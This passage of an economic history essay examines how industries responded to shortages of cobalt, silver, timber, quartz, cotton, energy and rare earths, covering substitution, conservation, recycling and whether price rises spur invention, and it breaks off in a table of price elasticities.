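Almost all the batteries in the last column contain cobalt. Their number more than tripled between 2020 and 2023, so LFP did not keep pace in those years, although it slowed the growth. After 2023, LFP took most of the market growth. From 2024 to 2025, car sales rose by 20 percent, while the share of non-LFP batteries fell from a little over half to less than 45 percent. Since 1.2 × 0.45/0.50 is 1.08, the quantity of these batteries grew by at most about 8 percent. Cutting the cobalt in each battery by 7 percent would have kept total use level.

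LFP therefore took about 28 years from its discovery, and about 17 from its first use in a car, to reach half of new production, or about nine years from the start of the price rise in 2016. Cobalt's price was probably not the main reason for its success. The IEA reports that LFP batteries were on average more than 40 percent cheaper in 2025 than nickel-manganese-cobalt batteries, after their price fell by more than 15 percent in one year. LFP also gained share in 2023 and 2024, when cobalt was getting cheaper. Most of the production is in China, but LFP is spreading elsewhere. In developing and emerging economies outside China, two thirds of the electric cars sold in 2025 had LFP batteries, twice the share of 2023, largely because buyers there import Chinese cars.

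*The cobalt market revisited*, a study of the market up to 2018, found that users' adjustments had done little to offset the dominance of cheap Congolese cobalt, cobalt's status as a by-product, and its technical advantages over substitutes. It predicted more small adjustments and occasional price spikes. Prices did spike, but the move to LFP was a larger adjustment than the study predicted.

The price of cobalt spiked again in 2025, more than doubling over the year. The Congo, which mines about 70 percent of the world's cobalt, stopped exporting it in February to raise the price from its lowest in years. In October the government replaced the ban with quotas, and set those for 2026 and 2027 at less than half of what the country had produced in 2024. Duramag's *Why Cobalt Prices Are Climbing* (2025) reports that buyers were ordering earlier than usual, and that the costs of alnico and samarium-cobalt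 magnets were rising. Duramag sells both kinds of magnet, but their costs were almost certainly going up. Makers of samarium-cobalt magnets also faced China's export controls.

Carmakers suffered much less. More than half of their batteries contained no cobalt, and the rest contained less than they once had. A 75-kilowatt-hour battery with the 8:1:1 electrode contains around 7 kilograms of cobalt, so a rise of $29 a kilogram would add about $200 to the cost of the car. The shortage was inconvenient but did not limit production, and cobalt sold before the ban also helped cover the first months. In 2016 the same cutoff would have affected most electric cars, although there were far fewer of them.

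### Silver in solar cells

Sunlight frees electrons in the silicon of a solar cell, and thin metal lines on the surface collect them as current. Manufacturers usually print these lines with a silver paste. Copper is a far cheaper conductor, but its atoms can migrate into the silicon and create defects where the freed electrons are lost. Copper also oxidizes when heated in air, so it can't simply go through the same furnace as silver paste. Factories can avoid both problems by plating copper from a solution onto a thin layer of nickel that keeps the copper out of the silicon. BP Solar sold cells with plated copper contacts in the 1990s, and SunPower did so in the 2000s, but silver paste was simpler and most of the industry stayed with it.

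Instead of replacing silver, solar manufacturers printed narrower lines, which over the years greatly reduced the amount of silver in each cell. The industry still used more than twice as much silver in 2024 as in 2020.

| Year | Average silver price per ounce | Silver used in solar (million ounces) | New solar capacity (gigawatts) | Silver per watt (milligrams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $21 | 82 | about 140 | 18 |
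| 2024 | $28 | 197 | about 600 | 10 |
| 2025 | $40 | 187 | about 650 | 9 |

The silver amounts come from *Solar silver thrifting not enough to curb demand*, and the 2025 price comes from pv magazine USA's *Silver demand from PV industry expected to drop 19% this year* (2026). Silver per watt is approximate because it is the silver factories used divided by the wattage of the panels customers installed, and some panels are still in warehouses.

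From 2020 to 2024, the silver used per watt of solar capacity fell by 44 percent, but annual installations grew to 4.3 times their 2020 level, so they used about 2.4 times as much silver. Silver per watt fell by about 13 percent a year, while installations grew by 44 percent a year. Keeping total silver use level would have required cutting silver per watt by 31 percent a year.

Solar's silver use finally fell in 2025. The Silver Institute's *Silver Market in a Deficit for Fifth Straight Year* says rising silver costs and fierce competition led manufacturers to speed up thrifting and substitution. By these rough figures, though, silver per watt again fell by about 13 percent, no faster than before. The bigger change was slower growth in installations, which rose by less than 10 percent, so thrifting that had been too slow to offset the boom was now enough to reduce total silver use. Analysts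 expect that total to fall by another 19 percent in 2026, to about 151 million ounces. If installations hold steady, that would require faster thrifting, but part of the fall may come from making fewer panels.

Solar demand had little to do with the price of silver. The Chinese business column 正解局 (2026) reports in *银价疯涨，亏损500亿的光伏行业要拆“定时炸弹* that silver cost $29 an ounce at the start of 2025, briefly rose above $120 in early 2026, and fell to about $60 by October. Investors did much of the buying, and demand for coins and bars rose by 14 percent in 2025. Solar took only about a sixth of the 1.13 billion ounces the world used that year, so solar manufacturers could cut their own silver bills but could do little about the price.

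If a panel uses 10 milligrams of silver per watt, that silver costs about 0.9 cents per watt when the metal is $29 an ounce and 3.9 cents when it is $120. Chinese panels were selling for only around 10 cents a watt. By the end of 2025, silver paste made up more than 30 percent of the cost of a cell, more than any other item.

Manufacturers have several ways to use less silver without waiting for new discoveries:

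- Copper powder with a silver coating can replace pure silver in the paste, and reduces silver use to between 20 and 50 percent of its former level. It suits existing factories best, but the copper may still oxidize or migrate over a panel's life.
- Copper plating can remove the silver entirely and raise efficiency by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, but the equipment is expensive. 正解局 reports that the Chinese manufacturer Aiko makes plated cells at a scale of gigawatts a year, and that more than 95 percent come out usable.
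- Pure copper paste would be cheaper than plating but is still in the laboratory. Researchers at Georgia Tech used it in cells of the most common type and reached an efficiency of up to 24.3 percent, according to Casey (2026), in *Georgia Tech researchers use copper paste in TOPCon solar cells*.

The largest commitment so far came in July 2026, when LONGi, one of the biggest Chinese manufacturers, began production on a line that can make 21 gigawatts of solar cells with copper contacts a year (*Longi starts 21 GW production of copper-metallized back-contact solar cells*, 2026). At full output, the line would supply about 3 percent of the world's yearly installations. In *LONGi’s alloy metallisation rollout charts technological route out of PV industry slump*, Willis (2026) describes the line as part of the company's effort to escape the industry's slump through new technology.

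The solar industry may be able to cut its silver use further. A pilot line in Freiburg, Germany, replaced most of the silver with copper and nickel, cutting silver use to 1.1 milligrams a watt without losing efficiency (Rojas, 2026, *A pilot solar line in Freiburg cut silver loading to 1.1 milligrams*). At that level, 650 gigawatts of panels would need about 23 million ounces, an eighth of what the industry used in 2025. But a pilot line can't show whether the contacts will last the 25 years or more that buyers expect of a panel.

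Copper contacts were in commercial use decades before the price of silver rose, yet they are still far from half of new production. Factories could always buy silver at some price, so they could keep making solar panels. But the higher price has made panels more expensive to produce, in an industry that already had too many factories.

### Why the substitutes were ready

In each of these cases, someone was already selling the substitute when the price rose. Nickel capacitors had been in production for 14 years before the first Russian delay, and ferrite magnets for about 25 years before the invasion of Zaire. LFP had been in cars for eight years when cobalt prices began to rise in 2016, and copper-plated solar cells were about 30 years old in 2025. The price rises gave manufacturers a reason to expand or improve production of something they already knew how to make.

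An early start matters more in a boom than in a slow market. The analyst writing for TTI Europe estimates that a new electronic component takes about five years to get from concept to sale, and Murata took eight. At 47 percent annual growth, an industry's output is nearly seven times as large after five years. If Murata had started its research in 1996, the capacitor boom would have ended before its first product was ready.

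Rapid growth also makes substitution easier once the substitute works, because manufacturers can build new lines for it without scrapping old ones. If every new line uses the substitute and every old line keeps running, use of the scarce material stays level, and the substitute reaches half of production when total output doubles. That takes 1.8 years at 47 percent annual growth, 3.8 years at 20 percent, and 14 years at 5 percent. Capacitor makers followed this pattern very closely between 1998 and 2000.

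Unlike most motors without rare earths, nickel and LFP were also cheaper even when the scarce metal was at an ordinary price, so manufacturers had no reason to switch back. Copper should have the same advantage in solar cells, but it became attractive just as the industry stopped expanding. More than 150 Chinese solar companies have gone bankrupt since 2024, and 11 of the 12 main manufacturers lost money in 2025. Most survivors would have to convert working lines to use copper, and they have little money to do it.

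## When did substitutes fail to arrive, and what helped instead?

Historians and economists mostly write about shortages that ended with a new material. Synthetic rubber and nickel capacitors left behind new factories, patents and people who were proud of their work. When no substitute came, the shortage usually ended less dramatically. The famous cases therefore make substitution look more effective than it is.

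Histories can greatly overstate how often substitution works if they cover successes more than failures. Suppose substitutes ended 40 of 100 shortages, and historians wrote about 32 of those successes but only 12 of the 60 failures. A reader might conclude that substitution works 73 percent of the time (32 of 44 cases), when the actual rate is 40 percent.

In *On the materials basis of modern society*, Graedel, Harper and colleagues (2013) question whether successes like the following two are routine or special cases. After the invasion of Zaire in 1978, General Motors and others developed excellent magnets without cobalt. More recently, General Electric developed turbine alloys with little or no rhenium, a very rare metal. But the cobalt-free magnets contained neodymium, a rare earth, and their makers faced a shortage of rare earths in 2010.

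American railroads around 1900 and makers of military radios in the 1940s searched hard for substitute materials but didn't find them in time. Both industries got by, so these are not the worst cases, but historians have little to study when a product never reached the market for lack of a material.

### Railroad ties and the feared timber famine

By 1900 Americans had cut so much of their forest that many expected wood to run out. President Theodore Roosevelt warned of a timber famine in 1905. According to the usual account, which Tilton repeats, the shortage never came because coal, oil and gas replaced wood as a fuel, and steel, cement and plastics replaced it as a building material.

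Railroads used perhaps a fifth of the country's wood in the 1880s. They replaced wooden bridges and cars with steel ones, but most of their wood went into ties, the beams that lie across the track bed and hold the rails, and they found no good replacement for these.

In 1910 American railroads bought about 148 million ties. About 27 million went into new track, and the other 120 million or so replaced ties that had rotted or worn out. The railroads had roughly 350,000 miles of track, counting sidings, with about 2,900 ties to the mile, or about a billion ties in all. At that rate of replacement, a tie lasted a little over eight years.

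The government had been studying alternatives for decades. The U.S. Department of Agriculture's *Report on the Relation of Railroads to Forest Supplies and Forestry*, the first bulletin of its forestry division, already included appendices on metal ties and on preserving wood. Steel ties cost more, rusted, and could short-circuit the signals railroads sent through the rails. Early concrete ties cracked. *Forest Service Circular No. 35* concluded that nobody had devised a substitute that was "either economical or desirable," since wood held the rails in line and gave the track some spring.

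Some railroads tried to grow their own timber for ties. The Santa Fe planted millions of eucalyptus seedlings in southern California starting in 1906, but the wood split and did not hold spikes well.

Railroads reduced their need for new wood by making each tie last longer. *The Depletion Myth* (Olson, 1971) argues that the timber famine never came largely because railroads learned to use wood more economically, above all by treating it with chemicals. Workers put the ties in a steel cylinder and forced creosote into the wood. Creosote is an oil made from coal tar that kills the fungi and insects that destroy wood. A treated tie could last 25 to 30 years or more. Treatment also let railroads use red oak, gum and other plentiful woods that rot quickly when untreated, so they depended less on white oak.

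In 1838 an Englishman patented the pressure treatment of wood with creosote. European railways used it widely while American railroads still had cheap wood and let their ties rot. In 1910 American railroads treated only about a fifth of their new ties. Newer methods that left less creosote in the wood lowered the cost, and by the late 1920s they treated most new ties.

The saving in wood follows from a simple relation:

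ties replaced per year = ties in track / average life of a tie

A rail network with a billion ties needs 125 million replacements a year if each tie lasts eight years, and 36 million if each lasts 28 years. By the early 1950s American railroads were buying only about 30 million ties a year, even though they had more track than in 1910.

But the saving came late. A railroad that treated every new tie from 1910 would have bought as many as before until about 1918, because the untreated ties already in its track kept rotting. Creosote therefore suited a slow depletion of forests, which gave railroads decades of warning, but it could not have ended a sudden shortage of wood. It also made railroads depend on imported coal tar products, and when the First World War interrupted shipments from Europe, some returned to zinc chloride, an older preservative that rain washes out of the wood.

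Wood still supports more than 90% of American track. The Railway Tie Association, a trade group, puts annual American sales of creosoted wood, including poles and pilings, at about 91 million cubic feet.

### Radio quartz in the Second World War

A thin plate of quartz vibrates at a steady frequency, set mainly by its thickness, when a circuit applies a voltage to it. Radios use this vibration to stay on their channel. In late 1939 the American military decided to use quartz crystals widely in its radios. American firms made about 100,000 crystal units that year according to Bottom's *A History of the Quartz Crystal Industry in the USA* (1981), or half as many according to Frondel's *History of the Quartz Oscillator-Plate Industry, 1941-1944* (1945). From 1941 to 1945 the firms made about 30 million. Bottom and Frondel both worked in the Army section that ran the program, so they knew it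 well but had reason to judge it favorably.

Nearly all quartz good enough for radios came from Brazil. The United States imported 57,500 kilograms of quartz in 1940, of which about a tenth met that standard. At the usual yield of 20 to 30 plates a kilogram, the usable quartz would have made 115,000 to 170,000 plates, but the military would soon need millions a year.

The government tried to increase the supply, with little success. Independent miners dug the quartz with hand tools, and even the best mines moved about 10,000 tons of earth and rock for each ton of crystal (Johnston and Butler, 1946, *Quartz crystal in Brazil*). When American buyers doubled what they paid, they got less quartz, because many miners worked only until they could afford supplies. A German submarine sank a large shipment of crystals, and another cargo ship sank with bulldozers bound for the mines. A second load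 of machinery reached Brazil, but there were few roads to the mines and little fuel. Prospectors in the United States found only a few tons of usable quartz, mostly in Arkansas.

Flying the quartz north worked better. It cost $2 a pound, which the Army could easily justify when good crystals sold for $5 to $30 a pound.

Bottom credits conservation more than new supply with meeting the shortage. To cut a plate that vibrates properly, a worker has to know how the atoms in the crystal line up. The crystal's natural faces show this, so manufacturers at first used only stones with intact faces. Stones without faces were cheap and fairly plentiful, and X-rays could show their alignment too. Most factories had X-ray machines by early 1943, but many were reluctant to change, so the Army required them in most contracts to use some stones without faces.

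Manufacturers also made the plates smaller and learned to cut stones of less than 200 grams, which they had considered uneconomical. Officials stopped giving quartz to most firms that wasted it. Frondel estimates that the new industry spoiled about half as much quartz as it turned into finished plates. Few of the manufacturers, who included a former undertaker and makers of lampshades, had any experience with crystals.

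By mid-1943, about twenty months after the Army set up its crystal section, factories were making enough crystal units to meet demand. Raw quartz remained scarce until the end of the war.

Then the units began to fail in storage and in use. Grinding had left loose particles on the surface of the plates, and when moisture detached them, the frequency shifted. Factories were making a million units a month, nearly all of which would become useless. Etching the plates with acid prevented the fault, but the Army did not require etching until 1944, and the Army eventually had to destroy millions of older units. At Frondel's figure of about a dozen plates a pound, each million units had taken some 80,000 pounds of quartz, more than the country had imported in 1939. Two engineers at the radio company RCA had reported in April 1941 that etching reduced failures. The company kept their memorandum confidential,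 though sharing it might have saved more quartz than any new mine supplied.

### Why synthetic quartz took so long

Other crystals produce a stronger electrical effect than quartz, but they are less stable. During the war, Bell Telephone Laboratories developed a synthetic crystal called EDT that could replace quartz in telephone equipment (McGahey, 2009, *Harnessing Nature's Timekeeper*). Radio transmitters still needed quartz, and wartime attempts to grow large quartz crystals failed.

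The basic method of growing quartz was already about forty years old. Between 1898 and 1908 the Italian mineralogist Giorgio Spezia had dissolved quartz in a hot alkaline solution under pressure and let the quartz settle on a small seed crystal. The crystal grew about a thousandth of an inch a day. In Germany, Richard Nacken improved the method and grew crystals an inch across, but had to refill the vessel every 24 hours.

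Charles Sawyer, an American industrialist, met Nacken in the summer of 1945 and estimated that making the process commercial would take "at least one year" of work. Bell began its own project in March 1946, and the Army paid Sawyer's company and a college to work on the problem in parallel. According to Rock & Gem's *How is synthetic quartz made*, the crystals that researchers could grow reliably in 1950 were still too small for most uses, and commercial production of large crystals began in the late 1950s. Sawyer's new company, now *Sawyer Technical Materials LLC*, was founded in 1956.

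The work took about ten years longer than Sawyer's minimum. The researchers had enough money, so McGahey attributes the extra time to the newness of the field and the amount of work. They had little theory to guide them and had to learn from experiments, which took a long time because quartz grows slowly. Austin reports in *Quartz Crystal* that even in 1994 a commercial run normally lasted 30 to 60 days.

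Synthetic quartz took about fifteen years from 1941 to reach commercial use and thirty to supply half the American market. Austin reports that American users consumed more natural than synthetic quartz until 1971. Synthetic quartz was a new source of supply rather than a substitute, because it is the same mineral as natural quartz. The process turns small, abundant pieces of ordinary quartz into the large, flawless crystals that are scarce.

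### A survey of 62 metals

Even carefully chosen case histories can't show how often substitutes are available. Graedel and colleagues therefore tried to cover all metals and metalloids (elements such as silicon that share some properties of metals). For each of 62 elements, they listed the uses that together made up at least 80 percent of its consumption by weight in 2008. They then looked for the best available substitute for each use by reading the technical literature and interviewing materials scientists and product designers.

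They rated each substitute's performance as exemplary (12.5), good (37.5), adequate (62.5) or poor (87.5). On their scale, a metal scores 0 if it has exemplary substitutes for all its major uses and 100 if it has no substitute that is even adequate. They use tungsten as a worked example.

| Use of tungsten | Share of use | Best substitute | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting and drilling tools | 50% | Boron nitride | Adequate |
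| Filaments, electrodes and welding | 15% | Molybdenum | Good |
| Tool steels | 8.5% | Molybdenum | Good |
| Turbine alloys | 8.5% | Nickel and molybdenum alloys | Good |
| Other | 18% | Various | Not rated |

Without the unrated uses, the weighted average is (50 × 62.5 + 32 × 37.5)/82, or about 53, so tungsten's substitutes are adequate overall.

None of the 62 elements had exemplary substitutes for all its major uses. This standard is demanding, because a metal whose substitutes were all merely good would also fail it. More worryingly, a dozen had inadequate substitutes, or none, for their major uses. The Conversation's *Metals in your smartphone have no substitutes* lists ten of these, including rhenium, rhodium, strontium, yttrium, europium and dysprosium. Copper, chromium, manganese and lead also had no good substitutes for their major uses, although aluminum and zinc had fairly good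 ones.

For many rare earths and platinum-group metals, the best substitute was another metal from the same group. Switching between them helps little if one country or one kind of mine supplies the whole group. After 2010, for instance, some magnet makers replaced dysprosium with terbium, which is even scarcer.

Graedel and colleagues conclude that in many cases no price, however high, would produce a suitable substitute without a serious loss of performance. Their method probably makes substitution look harder than it is, the opposite of the bias in famous cases, because it lists only the uses each metal still had in 2008. Aluminum had replaced copper in most long-distance power lines decades earlier, so the survey doesn't count that substitution. Most of the palladium in capacitors had also been replaced by then.

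Ratings of how well substitutes perform are also a poor guide to how much of a metal users can save. Dysprosium was among the elements with the worst substitutes, yet magnet makers saved much of it after 2010 by placing it more precisely. People also accept merely adequate products in an emergency, as wartime bottlers did.

The survey is still useful for judging a sudden shortage, because a material unknown in 2013 could hardly have been in factories by 2015, but it is less useful for judging the next twenty years.

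### Goeller and Weinberg's case for optimism

H. E. Goeller and Alvin Weinberg argued that industrial society could eventually do without nearly all scarce minerals. They presented the argument in a Dutch lecture, *Age of substitutability* (1975), and published it in *Science* in 1976 and in an economics journal as *The Age of Substitutability* (Goeller and Weinberg, 1978).

Goeller and Weinberg start from the uses of a material instead of its deposits. People need mercury for the job it does in a switch or a chemical plant, and something else can usually do that job. They went through the main uses of mercury and found an alternative for each. They argued that a society could live well mainly on iron, aluminum, magnesium, glass, cement, plastics and wood. The Earth's crust contains practically unlimited iron, aluminum and magnesium, and extracting them from common rocks and clays would take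 only moderately more energy than using today's good ores. They made exceptions for fossil fuels, for phosphorus, which crops need, and for a few trace elements. Their conclusion depends on plentiful energy, which they expected from nuclear or solar power once fossil fuels ran out.

American industry's use of mercury fell from about 2,000 tonnes in 1980 to less than 400 in 1997, which is fairly good support for the argument that industry can find substitutes for a raw material. But mercury had not run out. Its users gave it up mainly because it is poisonous and governments restricted it, and even with that pressure the change took most of two decades.

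Ayres, in *On the Practical Limits of Substitution*, thinks that extreme optimism and extreme pessimism both conflict with the facts. Ayres's best illustration of the optimistic view is lighting, which moved from torches to candles, oil lamps, gaslight, electric bulbs and fluorescent tubes. The next step, to LEDs, came just as Graedel and colleagues published their survey, which rated europium as very hard to replace. Europium was mainly used to produce red light in fluorescent lamps. LEDs need far less of it, so the change of lamp removed most of the need for europium without anyone finding a substitute element. The price of europium oxide fell from several thousand dollars a kilogram in 2011 to less than $100 by the end of the decade.

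This supports Goeller and Weinberg's point about uses, but engineers had been working on LEDs for decades, mainly to save electricity. Goeller and Weinberg were describing a transition that could take a century or more. Society could eventually live without a metal even if factories can't replace it within five years, but the short-term limit matters more early in a boom.

### When other relief is faster

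Making products last longer relieves a shortage immediately if it can be done to products already in use. Drivers in 1942 could save rubber the same day by slowing down, but railroads could not treat ties with creosote once they were laid. A new technology in a boom often has little existing equipment to preserve, and most of the demand for materials comes from building more of it.

Recycling is also weak in a boom, because today's scrap comes from products that people bought years ago, when there were fewer of them. If use grows at a rate g each year, products last L years, and recyclers recover a fraction r of the material, then

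share of demand met by old products = r / (1 + g)^L

If products last 12 years and all their material is recovered, recycling can meet 79 percent of demand when use grows by 2 percent a year, but only 11 percent when it grows by 20 percent. Graedel and colleagues report that in China in 2005, more than ten times as much nickel went into new products as came out of old ones, and most of the scrap came from factories. Recycling is faster than substitution when demand has leveled off and scrap collectors already exist. It is also fast when factories can reuse their own waste.

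New supply can arrive within months if someone has already mined the material and the difficulty is sorting or moving it. That is why planes helped with Brazilian quartz when a higher price and bulldozers did not. Opening a new mine usually takes longer than switching to a substitute already on sale, but it may take less time than developing a substitute still in the laboratory.

A fall in demand relieves a shortage fastest, and its cause usually lies outside the industry. The palladium shortage eased when the technology boom ended in 2001, and the quartz shortage eased even faster when the war ended. The Army canceled its contracts, and within a year more than half of the roughly 130 American crystal makers had closed or left the business. Commercial buyers then had less reason to pay for a substitute, as also happened when rare-earth prices collapsed after 2011. Research on synthetic quartz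 continued partly because the Army feared it would need Brazilian crystals again in another war and kept paying for the work.

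## Do shortages speed up invention?

In nearly every shortage that substitution relieved, someone had invented the substitute years earlier. That leaves open whether shortages also lead to new inventions, and how soon. Tilton found no stable relation between the price of tin and the number of tin-saving inventions. Other economists have since looked for such a relation in other materials, using a theory of directed technical change, in which research shifts toward saving particular inputs, or making better use of them, as their prices and supplies change.

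### Which way research turns

Suppose an industry uses two inputs, and an inventor can make either one go 1 percent further. The invention is worth about 1 percent of what the industry spends on the input it saves, so research tends to follow spending. A shortage raises the price of the scarce input, which makes each ton saved more valuable. It also reduces the quantity in use, so there are fewer tons to save. Economists call these the price effect and the market-size effect.

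The elasticity of substitution, σ, decides which effect wins. If X₁ and X₂ are the quantities of the scarce and the plentiful input, then

spending on the scarce input / spending on the other ∝ (X₁/X₂)^((σ − 1)/σ)

The table shows what happens when the supply of the scarce input halves and the supply of the other stays the same.

| σ | Relative price of the scarce input | Relative spending on it | Where research moves |
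|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as high | 2 times as high | Toward saving the scarce input |
| 1 | 2 times as high | Unchanged | No change |
| 2 | 1.4 times as high | 0.7 times as high | Toward using the plentiful input better |

When the elasticity of substitution between two inputs (σ) is below one, firms have to keep buying the scarce input even at very high prices, and inventors help them use less of it, which is called thrifting. When σ is above one, firms switch to the plentiful input and inventors work on improving it. Research can ease the shortage in both cases.

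The theory also predicts that if σ is above two, research can raise demand for the plentiful input so much that its relative price ends up higher than before, even though there is more of it.

### Cotton machines during the American Civil War

In 1860 British cotton mills got 77 percent of their raw cotton from the American South and 17 percent from India. After the American Civil War broke out in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded Southern ports. By 1862 India supplied 74 percent of Britain's cotton imports.

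Indian cotton was hard to use. Its small seeds clung to the fibers, and American gins, the machines that remove seeds, tended to cut up the fibers. Traders also added dirt or salt water to make the bales heavier. Mills needed better gins, better openers and scutchers to loosen and clean the packed cotton, and better carding machines to remove the remaining dirt.

Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (published in *Econometrica* in 2015), compared British patents for the machines that mattered for Indian cotton with patents for 19 other groups of preparation and spinning technology from 1855 to 1876. Before the war, these machines accounted for 4 to 6 percent of the patents. Their share began to rise in the first year of the war, peaked above 15 percent in 1863, and was back to 6 percent by 1867. Compared with the other groups, their patents roughly tripled. The number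 of patents that owners later paid to renew rose by at least as much, although this result is less certain statistically. The increase suggests that many of the new ideas were valuable.

Simple improvements came first. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker, received 53 orders during the war to alter at least 1,085 carding machines that mills already owned. Gin patents didn't peak until 1863 and 1864, partly because British firms had little experience with gins. Dobson & Barlow had made none just before the war and went through four designs in four years.

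The new machines also saved cotton. Hanlon estimates that mills wasted 22 percent of the weight of Indian cotton in 1862 but only 15.5 to 17.9 percent from 1866 to 1868. A mill could get 5 to 8 percent more yarn from the same cotton, which was far too little to make up for the missing American crop. The industry's output fell by as much as half, hundreds of thousands of workers lost their jobs or worked short hours, and production recovered only when the war ended.

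Prices moved as expected in theory for a high σ. Indian cotton at first became cheaper relative to American cotton as its market share grew. But its relative price began to rise in October 1862 and returned to its prewar level in 1863, although Indian cotton was still much more plentiful than American. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton had also become more plentiful relative to American cotton, but the quantities were too small to attract inventors, and their relative prices mostly stayed low. One earlier estimate of σ between Indian and American cotton is 1.96. Hanlon's estimates are above 5.5, but they are based on few observations.

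The war came as a surprise and the British government hardly intervened, so this is unusually good evidence that a shortage can redirect invention. But the evidence comes from a single event and only three groups of machines. The price of Indian cotton also started to recover before gin patents peaked, so buyers must have anticipated some of the improvements. Hanlon accepts that learning by doing could also explain the patents. Once customers wanted machines for Indian cotton, makers may have improved them simply because they were building more of them.

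The expectation of a long shortage probably strengthened inventors' response. Many people in Britain thought that the American South would grow less cotton without slavery, even after the war. An inventor who expected the shortage to last had more reason to spend money on a new machine.

### American energy use after 1973

Switching from one kind of cotton to another was difficult, but an economy has even fewer short-run alternatives to fuel. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Finite Resources and the World Economy*, describe American output with the production function

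Y = [(A × K^α × L^(1−α))^((σ−1)/σ) + (Aₑ × E)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is output, K capital, L labor and E fossil energy. Aₑ measures how much the economy gets out of each unit of energy, and A does the same for capital and labor together. The constant α sets the weight of capital. In a companion paper the economists estimated σ from American data since 1949 and got about 0.02. With so low a value, the economy needs energy in almost fixed proportion to everything else, and energy's share of costs rises and falls with its price.

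Given σ, they calculated Aₑ for each year from output, energy use and energy's share of income. Aₑ barely grew between 1949 and 1973, while energy use per worker rose in step with output per worker. Aₑ began to grow fast when the price of oil rose sharply in the 1970s, and energy use per worker has fallen since. Over the long run, energy's share of costs has been fairly stable, as it would be if σ were close to one. On this account, almost all substitution away from energy comes from changes in technology, which take decades to have a large effect.

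The model explains the change after 1973 with a fixed number of researchers, who can work either on saving energy or on everything else. If a fraction s of them work on energy, the yearly improvements are

growth of Aₑ = 0.19 × s^0.92

growth of A = 0.016 × (1 − s)^0.92

If a tenth of researchers work on energy, the economy gets 2.3 percent more out of each unit of energy every year, while progress in everything else slows from 1.6 to 1.45 percent a year. When oil is cheap, even this small slowdown may not be worthwhile. In a simulation that starts with plentiful oil, most research goes elsewhere and oil use rises for 46 years before falling.

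This is good evidence that the economy came to use less energy per unit of output, but weaker evidence that inventors were responsible. With σ at 0.02, Aₑ is almost the same as output divided by energy use. Even if energy's share of income doubled, the two would differ by only about 1.4 percent more. Aₑ therefore rises when someone invents a better engine, but also when drivers buy smaller cars, factories install equipment that was already on sale, or heavy industry moves abroad. The calculation uses no data on patents or the number of energy researchers.

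The causal claim also depends heavily on one turning point. In 1975 Congress passed a law setting fuel-economy standards for cars, which would have saved fuel even if fuel prices had been lower. The oil shock helped bring about the law, so the shortage may still have been the underlying cause, but it would have acted through regulation as well as through the rewards for research.

### Rare-earth patents after 2010

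Rare earths allow a comparison across many industries. In *Trade and industrial policy in supply chains*, Laura Alfaro and three other economists studied how firms responded to China's 2010 export restrictions. They gathered about 30,000 patents that mentioned rare earths or related technologies, and used a language model to classify each patent by industry and by whether it made better use of rare earths or helped replace them.

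The economists rated each industry's exposure by how much it depended on rare earths and how hard those metals were to replace. They compared industries before and after the restrictions, from 2002 to 2018. Outside China, each standard deviation of additional exposure was associated with 7.4 percent more of these patents after 2010. Industries in China, which still had plenty of rare earths, showed no clear effect.

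The 7.4 percent increase measures only the difference between more and less exposed industries. It excludes any increase common to both, which may be why it seems small when some prices had risen 45-fold. Outside China, exports and productivity also grew faster in the more exposed industries.

Some inventors reacted within a year or two. About a year after prices peaked in 2011, the Korean company Daesung Electric applied for a patent on a position sensor without rare-earth magnets, and gave the price of rare earths as its reason. The surge in patents faded after 2015, when China lifted the restrictions.

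Most of these inventions came too late to relieve the shortage that prompted them. Sprecher and colleagues estimate that the supply gap closed in about two years. The main method of saving dysprosium dated from 2002. The new inventions may have helped more by keeping demand low afterward, or by preparing firms for the export controls of 2025.

The economists also estimated σ between rare earths and labor in 12 manufacturing industries. The estimates ranged from 0.77 in transport equipment to 1.39 in textiles, and eight were below 1. They then simulated a Chinese export tax that tripled the price of rare earths for foreign buyers. The tax reduced GDP outside China by 0.013 to 0.029 percent, depending on the region, when the simulation included invention, and by around three times as much when it didn't.

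But there are no international data on how much each industry spends on rare earths, so the economists had to infer σ from the same patents they wanted to explain. The low values therefore don't independently confirm the theory. The GDP figures also come from the model rather than from measured savings of rare earths.

The results also depend on what the language model counted as an improvement. One example is a patent for golf balls containing rubber made with a neodymium catalyst. The invention may use neodymium well, but it would hardly help a motor maker who couldn't get magnets.

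Electric cars and wind turbines were also growing quickly in these years, which could have increased patenting without any shortage. The study adjusts for each industry's total number of patents, subsidies and demand. The decline in patenting after 2015, when both markets were still growing, is further evidence that the restrictions mattered.

### How strongly buyers respond to metal prices

Patents show that inventors reacted, but price elasticities of demand measure how much less material buyers use when prices rise. *Understanding market sensitivity* (Shojaeddini, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) estimated these elasticities for 74 non-fuel minerals. Within one year, demand was inelastic (an elasticity below one) for all 74. Supply was also inelastic.

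The elasticities for battery materials in the table come from *Estimating price elasticity of demand* (Shojaeddini, Alonso and Nassar, 2024). The other two columns follow from the constant-elasticity formula.

| Material | Price elasticity of demand | Fall in use if the price doubles | Price rise needed to absorb a 10 percent supply cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manganese | 0.04 | 3% | 14-fold |
| Nickel | 0.09 | 6% | 3.2-fold |
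| Lithium | 0.11 | 7% | 2.6-fold |
| Natural amorphous graphite | 0.36 | 22% | 1.3-fold |
| Cobalt | 0.45 | 27% | 1.3-fold |
| Natural flake graphite | 0.58 | 33% | 1.2-fold |

The manganese figure shows how severe a cutoff could be, though no formula is reliable for a 14-fold price rise. Demand for cobalt is the most elastic of the four, which fits the battery industry's success in doing without it. The same cobalt-free batteries also contain no nickel, but they affect total nickel demand much less because most nickel goes into stainless steel. Demand for all four metals became less elastic, in 2009 for nickel and as late as 2020 for lithium. A boom can therefore make buyers less sensitive to price when supply is tight.

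Demand for the major industrial metals also responds little to price. Fernandez (2018), in *Price and income elasticity of demand for mineral commodities*, compared seven metals across eight regions from 1980 to 2015. Demand for steel and aluminum responded most to price in South America, where the elasticities were only 0.18 and 0.27. Demand for aluminum, copper, lead, tin and zinc has also been inelastic over the long run, according to data from 12 countries that go back as far as 1840.

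These long-run figures may understate what invention can do, because most price spikes ended before the larger substitutions could take effect. Also, when a new technology spreads years after a price rise, statistical models can wrongly count it as part of a general trend.

The earlier case histories allow a rough comparison:

| Case | Time | Change in price | Change in use | Implied elasticity |
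|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, 2002 to 2011 | About 10 years | 5.7-fold rise | 10 to 18% below what it would have been | 0.06 to 0.12 |
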